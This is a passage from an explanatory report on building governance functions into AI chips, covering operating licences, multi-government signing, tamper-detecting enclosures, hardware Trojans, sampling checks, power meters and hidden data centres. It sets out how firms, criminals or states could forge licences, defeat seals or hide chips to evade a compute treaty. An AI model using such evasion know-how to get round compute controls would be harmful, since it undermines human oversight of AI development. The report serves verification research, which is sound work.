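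The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight limit, because designers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that protecting such circuits against eavesdropping and interference takes extra area. But even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5 per cent of the chip.

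The number of licences is a bigger problem. If 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed daily, the authority would have to produce a billion signatures a day, or about 11,600 a second. Computers can manage that, but the signing key could not stay locked in a vault. Each chip would also send out 160 KB of random numbers per renewal. (Petrie's figure of about 10 KB fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks.) The operator of a data centre kept off the internet to protect its secrets may object even to this output, because random numbers look just like encrypted data.

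Petrie would include some blocks of other types in case somebody finds a way to forge the signatures. One type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authority a copy, and a valid licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random each time. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. If the block accepted one guess a second, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year.

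### Paid features and nuclear locks

Chip makers already sell similar licences. Intel On Demand customers pay to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have, and RAND's researchers noted the resemblance to their own scheme. But a customer who doesn't pay Intel still has a working processor, and somebody who breaks the lock costs Intel a sale. An AI operating licence would control the whole chip, and a government might spend a great deal to break it.

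Nvidia has a closer equivalent in its software for sharing GPUs among virtual machines. According to Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ*, a virtual machine that cannot get a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes and then slows down. Customers can run the licence server themselves. For one of the products, however, Nvidia relies on the contract alone when a customer runs software directly on the machine or gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Large training runs normally use whole GPUs, so they resemble these cases, where Nvidia has no technical lock. Nvidia can sue a customer who breaks the contract, but this is of little use against a foreign government.

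Nuclear weapons offer a precedent with much higher stakes. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons, starting with those in Europe, with coded locks called permissive action links. A crew cannot arm such a weapon without a code from higher command. As with a licensed chip, physical possession of the device does not confer the authority to use it.

Beyond that resemblance, chip licences differ from warhead locks in three main ways. A warhead spends its life in storage and needs its code once, if ever, so a lock that stays shut by mistake does no harm on an ordinary day. A chip runs around the clock, and every missed renewal costs its owner money. Soldiers also guard the warhead, so if it is stolen the lock has to hold only until they recover it, whereas a smuggler could work on a chip for years. Finally, the government that holds the codes owns the warheads, but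 a chip licence would give one party lasting control over a machine that another party had bought.

### Licences signed by several governments

If one government held the only signing key, it could stop every licensed chip in the world by not signing new licences. Several governments could share this power instead if each chip were programmed to require signatures from a minimum number of them. The table shows the options for five governments.

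| Signatures required | Refusals that would stop the chips | Stolen keys that would forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a licence needs signatures from k of n governments, a forger needs k keys, and any n − k + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising k makes forgery harder and a shutdown easier.

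Petrie's firmware paper suggests a threshold such as two-thirds to protect against theft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) focuses on abuse of power, and suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

A threshold of one signature protects buyers well, but it would not restrain the signatories. Aarne and Petrie also want licences to guard against a government moving chips to a secret data centre and reporting them lost. If the missing chips could get no licences, other states would have less to fear from them. But if one signature were enough, the government that hid the chips could license them itself. The threshold has to be higher than the number of governments that might cheat together.

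A higher threshold makes absent signatories a problem. If all five had to sign, a failed server in one ministry could stop chips worldwide. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

A hostile signatory is a worse danger, which Aarne and Petrie analyse for updates to a guarantee processor's rules. These rules would also expire, so a government that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign updates. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group of governments extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. If that group is too small, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If there are only three signatories and an extension needs two, any two could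 still threaten to withhold it from the third.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto, on the argument that AI development affects everyone and should continue only if all the major parties consent. They think the veto would be more practical if it covered only chips used for research, not those running existing services. A related proposal would let every chip do some work without a current licence, such as running approved models or joining a small cluster with slow outside connections. A refusal to sign would then do less damage, but they expect this fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

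Governments can also lose their keys. With a threshold of three out of five, licensing could continue after two keys were lost, but if a third disappeared, nobody could issue a valid licence again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries, though each backup gives thieves another target. In the firmware design, the maker could replace a lost key by issuing an update with a new public key. In the embedded design, the factory wires the public keys into the blocks, so if a signatory state collapsed or left the treaty, every existing chip would still accept its signature.

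### Outages, stolen keys and coercion

Even without a hostile government, licensing adds a new way for a data centre to fail. To handle network failures, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and keeping a satellite link or a courier in reserve. But if licences last long enough to cover a week's outage, a thief can also run stolen chips for a week.

The embedded blocks lose their allowance in a power cut, so a data centre would need new licences for every chip before it could restart, perhaps while its network was still down. Under the firmware design, the chip would also lose the rest of its current licence, but the owner could have spare licences ready.

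Small failure rates also matter in a large cluster. If 10,000 chips renewed daily and one renewal in a million failed, a 29-day training run would have about a one in four chance of at least one failure. If each chip had 10,000 blocks with that same failure rate per block, about 2,900 renewals would fail. Owners could avoid most stoppages by renewing early, which would leave time to try again. Early renewal would not help if the block itself was faulty, and Petrie acknowledges that design flaws could block legitimate use.

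A thief with enough signing keys could license any number of chips indefinitely. In the firmware design, the maker's own key would be just as valuable, because the thief could use it to sign firmware with the licence check removed. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specialised security hardware, requiring several parties to cooperate, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen set of keys would let the thief license 5 per cent of the chips instead of all of them. Replacing the keys afterwards would have little effect on chips the thief already had, since the thief would not install the update.

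Even without a technical failure, the holder of the keys could use licences for coercion by withholding them during a trade dispute. China has already objected to the possibility of remote shutdown. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely shut down a country's nuclear facilities.

Engineers can somewhat limit the power to disable chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a regional lock, which lets a chip work only if it can prove it is close enough to an approved landmark server. The servers' operator could not single out one company's chips, but could still disable all the chips in a region by switching off the servers there.

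Proposals also differ on who should make the decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have the compute provider authorise chips, while CNAS would accept either the manufacturer or a regulator. In the firmware paper, Petrie argues against letting manufacturers decide, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity, but would let them distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

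Supporters can reply that governments already decide who gets AI chips. Petrie suggests that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. Aarne and Petrie argue that a shared system could be more transparent than control by one country. A chip that needs a licence may be worth accepting for a buyer who would otherwise get nothing. But a buyer who can already get unrestricted chips would take on a new risk, because an export ban can stop only future deliveries, while a refused licence would also stop chips the buyer had already paid for from working.

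## Protecting the function and checking that it is intact

A governance function needs protection from the chip's owner, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. If chips stop working when a licence expires, for example, their owner has a good reason to remove the licence check and plenty of time to try, with the chips in a building it controls. The owner, in turn, needs to know that the protected part of the chip does not steal secrets.

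O'Gara and colleagues define four standards of protection. A tamper-proof device would withstand every relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one withstands only those with smaller budgets. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has altered it, though it may not stop the attacker. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys.

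### Sealed enclosures

Engineers can build a tamper-detecting enclosure around a chip, a server or a whole rack. In one design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit inside constantly measures its electrical resistance or capacitance. Drilling through a wall changes the reading. In another, a transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver records their reflections, which change if somebody opens the lid or inserts a probe. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature and unusual voltages, and spread them out so that an attacker could not disable them all at one point. The sensors need a battery so that an attacker can't disable them by cutting the power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the power on even in transit, much as shippers keep some goods refrigerated.

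The right response to an intrusion depends on the function. If the chip only reports or proves things, erasing the secret key that signs its attestations is enough. The chip can then no longer produce valid ones, and the regulator knows to investigate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip also send a regular "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal would prompt a visit.

If the function restricts the chip, erasing the signing key might still leave the attacker with a working processor, so the response has to disable the chip itself. The enclosure could erase a key that the chip needs to start up. It could also trigger antifuses, tiny connections that stay open until a high voltage permanently closes them. A designer could scatter thousands of them through the chip so that closing them ruins it. Antifuses have to be part of the original design, but a manufacturer could fit an existing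 board with capacitors that discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits.

A physical fingerprint can provide some of this protection without a battery. Manufacturing leaves different small irregularities in each enclosure's conductor, and a circuit can measure these and calculate a secret key from them. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function (PUF). The key does not exist while the power is off, so an attacker cannot read it then. Cutting through the enclosure wall changes the measurements, so the circuit can't recover the key. The manufacturer could use the key to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run. But measuring the enclosure can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the fingerprint with active sensors. They also warn that if many chips ran the same firmware, a single leaked copy could make all of them usable again.

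### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Banks and governments have used sealed security processors for decades, but an AI chip is much harder to seal because its heat has to escape through the enclosure. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air cooling needs openings, which a designer could fill with metal foam so that nothing can pass straight through. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and release its heat at the wall. O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on chips like the B200.

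A larger enclosure is easier to design, because it does not have to fit around a particular chip. But someone has to open it whenever anything inside breaks, and every repair is an opportunity to tamper. If one GPU in 20 needed repair each year, a rack of 72 would have a 97.5 per cent chance of needing at least one repair within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, so that the rack can stay shut after a few failures.

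False alarms are tolerable if they only prompt a visit from an inspector, but expensive if they destroy the chip. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 had one false alarm every 100 years, the cluster would have about two a week. At $30,000 for an H100, the price that Baker and colleagues use, destroying those chips would cost about $3 million a year. That is only 1 per cent of what the chips in the cluster cost, but each loss could also interrupt a training run.

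In April 2025, IBM and a firm called Private Machines were selling four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for security processors. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public case of anyone breaking them, but thought a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They could not estimate the cost per device.

### Firms, criminals and states

Researchers with physical access have defeated the security of many commercial chips, including some from leading companies. Whether this rules out a governance function depends on who wants to remove it and how many chips they need. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary.

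| Adversary | Likely approach | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A firm avoiding fees or reports | Altering firmware, disguising work, exploiting errors in the licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| A well-funded criminal group | Physical attacks on selected chips, using equipment that anyone can buy | Make each chip expensive to break |
| A state | Laboratory work on individual chips, or a hidden change during design or manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

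Signed firmware and a sound root of trust would stop most of the tampering a firm is likely to try, and chips such as the H100 already have versions of both. These protections are weaker against a criminal group that can take the chip to a workshop. A sealed enclosure would help most against that kind of attacker.

A state could probably open any chip it chose, but would have trouble doing so thousands of times. If a laboratory needed one day per chip, 10,000 chips would take 27 years. That protection disappears if all the chips share a secret, because extracting it once would be enough. Each chip should therefore have its own key. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger from states. A change to the design or at the factory takes the attacker roughly the same effort whether it affects ten chips or a million.

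Adversaries also differ in how much they fear discovery. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from the CNAS report on governable chips. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very afraid of being caught. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and in an "openly adversarial" one, they don't care who finds out. A cloud company with a reputation to lose belongs near the minimally adversarial end. A state that cheats on a treaty it wants to preserve is a covert adversary, but it becomes an open one once it decides the treaty isn't worth keeping. A smuggler has already broken the law by moving the chips and has little more to lose if someone finds a broken seal.

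### Whether evidence is enough

Ansari argues that the right standard for governance hardware is tamper evidence backed by inspections. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes it likely that other countries will find out if a country diverts nuclear material, though it cannot physically prevent the diversion. Similarly, a government that attacked its own AI chips should leave traces that inspectors could find by examining the chips or comparing them with a registry. Protection would have to be strong enough to make cheating uneconomic for firms and criminals, but it would not have to withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

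Tamper evidence is also easier to build, because it doesn't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt seals, locks and cameras from nuclear inspections to AI data centres within one to three years, using 2 to 10 person-years of work. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but an owner would have to defeat the seals on thousands of machines without making a visible mistake.

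The case for demanding more is that a violation could end before anyone was able to stop it. Suppose a state breaks the seals on 10,000 H100s the day after an inspection. Like the thieves with fresh licences, it could train a model past the draft treaty's ceiling within three days. Inspectors returning after three months would find clear evidence of the violation, but long after it had ended, and nobody can confiscate every copy of a finished model. Cameras or a missing "all OK" signal could shorten the delay in detection to hours, but other governments would still have to decide on a response and carry it out before the training run ended.

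Petrie and Aarne therefore distinguish between claims about the past and promises about the future. If a developer wants to prove what its chips have done, tamper evidence is enough, because a verifier who finds a broken seal knows not to trust the records. If a government promises that its chips will never exceed some limit, the chips must disable themselves before anyone can remove the limit. Otherwise the government could change its mind and remove it.

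Tamper evidence is also useful only if someone can inspect the chip. Inspectors can't check the seals on a smuggled chip if they don't know where it is, and a state may refuse to let them in. Ansari's standard therefore suits functions that report or prove what happens in known data centres. It is too weak for an operating licence meant to stop stolen chips from working. Such a licence needs a tamper response at least strong enough to defeat smugglers. A self-destruct mechanism strong enough to stop a state would be a much larger undertaking, and a rival who learned to trigger it could destroy a country's data centres.

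### Trusting a chip that somebody else made

Even a perfect enclosure cannot protect against tampering at the factory. Under a treaty between the United States and China, American inspectors might have to rely on chips from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors on chips from Nvidia. Either company could have added a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that disables the function or falsifies its reports.

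Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might check such a chip. The designer would disclose the chip's source code, which describes its circuits in a specialised programming language. The verifier's engineers would search the code for back doors, then confirm that the layout, the map of every wire and transistor, matches the code and that the finished chips match the layout. In a treaty between rivals, the verifier can trust neither the designer nor the factory, whereas security researchers often assume that the designer is honest and only the factory is suspect. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with its source code among the problems that still need research.

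The verifier would also have to take over some of the designer's usual powers. Both sides would have to agree to revoke the designer's firmware-signing key and use one that the designer did not control. They would also need a list of correct attestation measurements from a source other than the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides start up a compliant system together and record the measurements themselves.

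### Open designs and joint manufacture

Disclosure is easier if the security part of the chip is small and its design is already public. Ansari notes that proposals for a guarantee processor recommend two such designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as an open design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as an open block that designers can build into larger processors. A rival government could examine either design without asking Nvidia to publish the rest of its GPU.

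If a design is published, outsiders can also look for flaws before anyone depends on it. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its test attacks on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their developers are more willing to fix them. Makers of commercial enclosures tend to keep their methods secret. Secrecy may slow an attacker, but a foreign government has little reason to trust a protection it cannot examine. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that a cheat would have to prepare for checks it did not know about.

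Flaws that aren't caught before manufacture can be very expensive to fix. Replacing four million H100s because of a fault in their circuits would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. According to Baker and colleagues, companies that reward outsiders for reporting hardware flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes substantial prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw in a verification system.

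A public design does not guarantee that a chip can be trusted. The maker could include a genuine OpenTitan block without connecting it to anything important, so the verifier has to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all three and accepting the majority result, so that no single manufacturer could falsify it. They also suggest using field-programmable gate arrays, because their regular, repeating structure leaves fewer places to hide an irregular circuit.

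The two sides could also supervise manufacture together. Harack and colleagues consider advanced chips very difficult to verify any other way. No known method can image tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers without destroying the chip, or prove that two chips are identical. But joint manufacture would expose trade secrets that companies such as TSMC and Nvidia guard closely, and their governments would probably object too.

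American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles depended on equipment that could confirm which missiles were leaving a Soviet factory, and engineers had started developing such methods years before the signing. That equipment did not have to contain the missile makers' best technology. A similar approach for AI would be to put the governance function on a separate, simpler chip, made with an older process that both sides could supervise and inspect, so that the AI chip itself could remain secret and fast.

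### The search for hidden circuits

To examine a finished chip, technicians strip away its layers one at a time and photograph each with a scanning electron microscope. Software reconstructs the circuits from the images and compares them with the disclosed design. Chip companies already use these methods to find manufacturing faults and to investigate patent disputes. The verifier would also have to examine the permanent memory that holds the first start-up program. That program helps produce the measurements used in attestation, so a malicious version could falsify them to hide its own presence.

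An advanced chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres across, so photographing every layer is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the security module, or taking 100 copies of the chip, stripping each to a different layer and photographing them all at once. The second shortcut works well against a Trojan in the factory's master pattern, because every copy contains it, but badly against changes to a few individual chips. If a change were visible in only one layer, technicians who picked an altered chip would have only a 1 in 100 chance of stripping it to that layer.

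Factory employees are another source of information. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's master pattern would normally need several approvals and leave a paper trail, so many employees would know about it. Any of them could blow the whistle, even if a government ordered them to keep quiet.

### How many chips to check

An examined chip is a destroyed chip, so the verifier can check only a sample. If a share f of the chips has been altered, a chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. As in Shavit's search for snapshots, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

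1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the verifier checks 300:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Replacing those 300 H100s would cost $9 million, which is bearable for the owner of a fleet of 100,000 that cost $3 billion. The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection in a fleet of that size. It also shows how long the altered H100s would take to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

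| Share altered | Altered chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 290 days | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 7.9 years | 29,956 |

Sampling takes few checks when many chips have been altered. The verifier would have to destroy almost a third of the fleet to have a good chance of detecting ten altered chips, but ten chips are of little use for a large training run. An intermediate number is more worrying. A state willing to wait could finish its run in under ten months with 100 altered chips, and 300 checks would have a 74 per cent chance of missing all of them.

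The formula depends on several assumptions. The verifier must choose at random from a complete list of chips, because an owner who can influence the choice will offer unaltered ones, and chips missing from the list can't be selected. The fleet must be much larger than the sample. In the table's last row it is not, so about 26,000 checks would be enough, fewer than the formula gives. Technicians must also recognise every altered chip they examine. If they overlooked half of them, the chance of finding one in 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent, and it would take about 600 checks to bring it back to 95.

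The 95 per cent figure is the chance that the verifier would find at least one altered chip if 1 per cent of the fleet had been altered, not the chance that a fleet that passes is clean. The result also describes the fleet only on the day of the sample. An owner could alter the remaining chips the following week, so those chips need seals even after a successful check.

Finally, sampling helps only if cheating requires altering many chips. Harack and colleagues give the example of a trusted group of AI chips in which a single altered chip might expose large amounts of unencrypted data to an outsider. Inspectors could not afford a sample large enough to reliably find one altered chip in 100,000. A verification system should therefore limit how much data any one chip can expose, for example by using separate keys.

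### How the owner can check for spying

The chip's owner also has reason to distrust the monitoring device. If it can read the chip's memory to count FLOP, it might also be able to copy the model, and a foreign government may have supplied it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design, and that owners scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The sampling formula works equally well for owners. If 1 per cent of the devices contained a transmitter, an owner who dismantled 300 would probably find one. But the owner may be worried about a transmitter in a single device in the most secret data centre, and sampling would probably miss it.

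It is safer to limit what any device can send. An owner could disconnect the devices from the internet and allow out only short messages in an agreed format. If a data centre's monitoring devices could together send 1 KB a day, leaking a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 1 byte each, would take about 274,000 years. If 10,000 devices could each send 1 KB a day, it would take only about 27 years, so the limit should cover the whole site. A limit on volume cannot protect short secrets such as encryption keys, which can fit into 32 bytes, so owners would also want to check that each message contained only what they expected. Disconnecting the devices would also prevent anyone from sending a command to sabotage them all at once.

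For analysis that needs more computing power, the two sides could share a trusted cluster, like the one in Shavit's scheme for checking training records. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the results. The owner controls the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, to prevent its information from leaking.

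### Devices outside the chip

Separate monitoring devices could avoid many of these difficulties. A verifier who measures a chip from outside does not have to trust its designer or factory. Operators could add the devices to existing data centres, and engineers could build them for security alone, without slowing down the AI chip. Baker and colleagues focus on network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines, and on sensors such as power meters. They treat cameras as a useful supplement.

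Network taps would reveal the most about the work, but the best places to put them are the hardest to reach. The fast links between chips in the same server are proprietary, and a manufacturer would have to redesign them to include a tap. Links between servers are slower, at about 100 GB a second, and their equipment is easier to replace, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside each server. A full recording would still fill a 1 TB drive every ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep only a random sample or analyse the data as it passed. Where confidential computing encrypts the traffic, the owner would also have to share decryption keys with the analysing device. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such recordings that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

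Power meters are simpler, and experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson and colleagues suggest that they can detect training. Putting one on every AI chip worldwide would take millions of meters. Putting one on each rack of 72 chips would take about 1,400 for a fleet of 100,000 chips, but the readings would be less precise. Precision matters because the verifier compares the power used with the power that the declared work should need. If that comparison were accurate to within 2 per cent, the owner of that fleet could hide the work of 2,000 chips in the margin of error. At 40 per cent utilisation, 2,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Baker and colleagues therefore think that outside devices best suit rules that would still work if a small amount of computing went undeclared.

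Cameras can show whether anyone has removed a chip, opened its enclosure or interfered with a meter, but not what the chip is calculating. Data centres already use cameras for security. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that reveal tampering, and it checks building plans for hidden rooms during construction. Inspectors could do the same at a new data centre before any chips arrive.

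Harack and colleagues think that serious investment could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable within a few years. They would rely on purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where software could analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. Their plan depends on equipment that does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around both on-chip functions and outside devices.

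The monitoring devices also need protection, since the building's owner can reach them as easily as the chips, but they are easier to protect. A power meter gives off little heat and contains no trade secrets, and inspectors who find a flaw in one can replace it without discarding a $30,000 processor. However, a meter cannot stop a forbidden training run or travel with a stolen chip, so it could replace many reporting functions but not an operating licence.

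## How many chips would carry the function, and when

A built-in function governs only the chips that have it. When a scheme began, almost none of the world's AI chips would have the function, and many of the chips its designers were concerned about would already be in data centres.

### Development and spread

According to Ansari, CNAS researchers expected development to take 18 months to four years, and allowed another four years for the function to spread widely enough. If the leading firms began in January 2027, the first chips with the function would go on sale between the middle of 2028 and the start of 2031, and the function would become widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

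Weaker versions could arrive sooner. CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates for exported chips, then making new chips tamper-evident, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. It also suggested requiring the security features before anyone had decided how to use them, so that a government could switch them on quickly in an emergency.

Once a new design is ready, it can take over sales quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped its first 200,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024. By the third quarter of 2025, Blackwell made up 86 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip shipments. Most of the four years would therefore be spent waiting for the existing stock of chips to matter less.

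Owners are slow to retire old chips. Epoch AI thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, and CNAS (2026) reports that an H100 costs more to rent today than it did several years ago. Old chips are becoming a smaller share of the total more because new ones are being added than because old ones are being retired. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, every new chip had the function and no old chip was retired, the share of capacity without the function after t years would be 1 ÷ 3.3^t. The table adds two slower growth rates because CNAS also reports that the supply of new chips is running into limits on manufacturing capacity.

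| Annual growth in capacity | Unfitted after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |

At the recent rate, four years looks like a cautious estimate. But a small share of the stock can still provide a lot of computing power. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours. Delay would also add to the unfitted stock, which would be about 20 times as large at the start of 2031 as in the middle of 2028 if capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

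### What is ready now

These dates hold only if engineers know what to build. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published descriptions rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms appear at two levels because a simple version is ready but a stronger one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
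| Near-term (engineering but no basic research) | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation using commercial security features |
| Needs research and development | FLOP meters on the chip, proof of training, certificates from a guarantee processor, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must sign for, limits on networking built into the chip |

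Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature. The mechanisms that work today mostly suit a government regulating companies that cooperate. The exception is physical inspection, which is ready and would also be useful under a treaty, but inspectors cannot watch every chip continuously.

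Parts of the ranking are already out of date. Ansari gave a low rating to attestation of training on AI chips partly because the protected environments on GPUs did not extend across several chips, and Nvidia's now cover a rack of 72 chips. That is still far fewer than a training run on 10,000 chips would need, and the wider coverage does not protect against an owner with a laboratory, so the overall pattern holds.

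### The chips nobody has listed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many existing frontier AI chips a treaty body could find. They could match 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located the buildings for just 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking only for very large sites.

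These numbers are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* weights each chip by its peak 8-bit speed, so one of Google's Ironwood chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, while Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15. A register would have to list physical chips, and the 1.12 million H100-equivalents in China correspond to roughly three million of them.

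The term "known owner" also overstates what is known about who holds the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing Nvidia's sales among customers using the company's remarks about its revenue, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. Nobody tracked individual chips, so if a company had quietly resold 10,000 GPUs, they would still be in its total. The figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which one estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put at more than 100,000 in 2024.

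Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show who is using them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

The count of 20.2 million covers chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of them were already running. At the recent growth rate, the total sold would have passed 60 million by early December 2026.

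### Why hidden chips become the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a treaty into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as the computation needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable well before the other two problems do. Inspectors can monitor a known chip just as well whether the limit is high or low. New chips come from a handful of factories, which a treaty body could watch or, in the worst case, close. But hidden chips become harder to find because a smaller violation fits in a smaller building, which is harder to tell apart from others.

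The table combines their description of each size of site with the time its chips would need at 40 per cent utilisation. The two limits are the lowest and highest ceilings on training in the proposals they reviewed.

| Hidden site, in H100s | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 290 days |
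| 10,000 | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 790 years |

Inspectors who could find every site of 10,000 chips or more would have little to fear from smaller sites if the treaty's ceiling were 10^27. But under a ceiling of 10^24, a site they would probably miss could exceed the limit in a month. Electricity records don't help much in finding sites that small, because a site with 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

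The dividing line at 10,000 chips is tentative because it rests largely on one software classifier for satellite images, which detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier was tested on buildings that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state tries to conceal them.

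How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest developers will stay ahead and can use their models to defend against weaker ones. On that view, regulators need only govern the frontier as it moves, and a few thousand missing chips are tolerable. The argument fails if a model of some fixed ability is dangerous in anyone's hands and defence is harder than attack. Inspectors enforcing a treaty meant to keep such a model from ever existing would have to find smaller sites each year.

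Hidden capacity also depends on when tracking starts. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a cheat could use only chips sold earlier, and detection would be a problem mainly at the start of the treaty. Each year of untracked sales adds to the chips investigators would later have to find.

### More designers, fewer factories

A function has to be fitted to each chip design separately. From July to September 2025, the five designers that Epoch AI tracks shipped at least 13 different models, and a verifier would have to examine each one. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews ways of checking that a factory has made a chip as designed and finds that no single technique is enough, so every extra design means another set of overlapping checks.

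Custom chips provide 30 per cent of new computing power, and Google accounts for most of that. At the end of 2025 Google owned TPUs equivalent to almost four million H100s, according to Epoch AI, or about a fifth of the world total.

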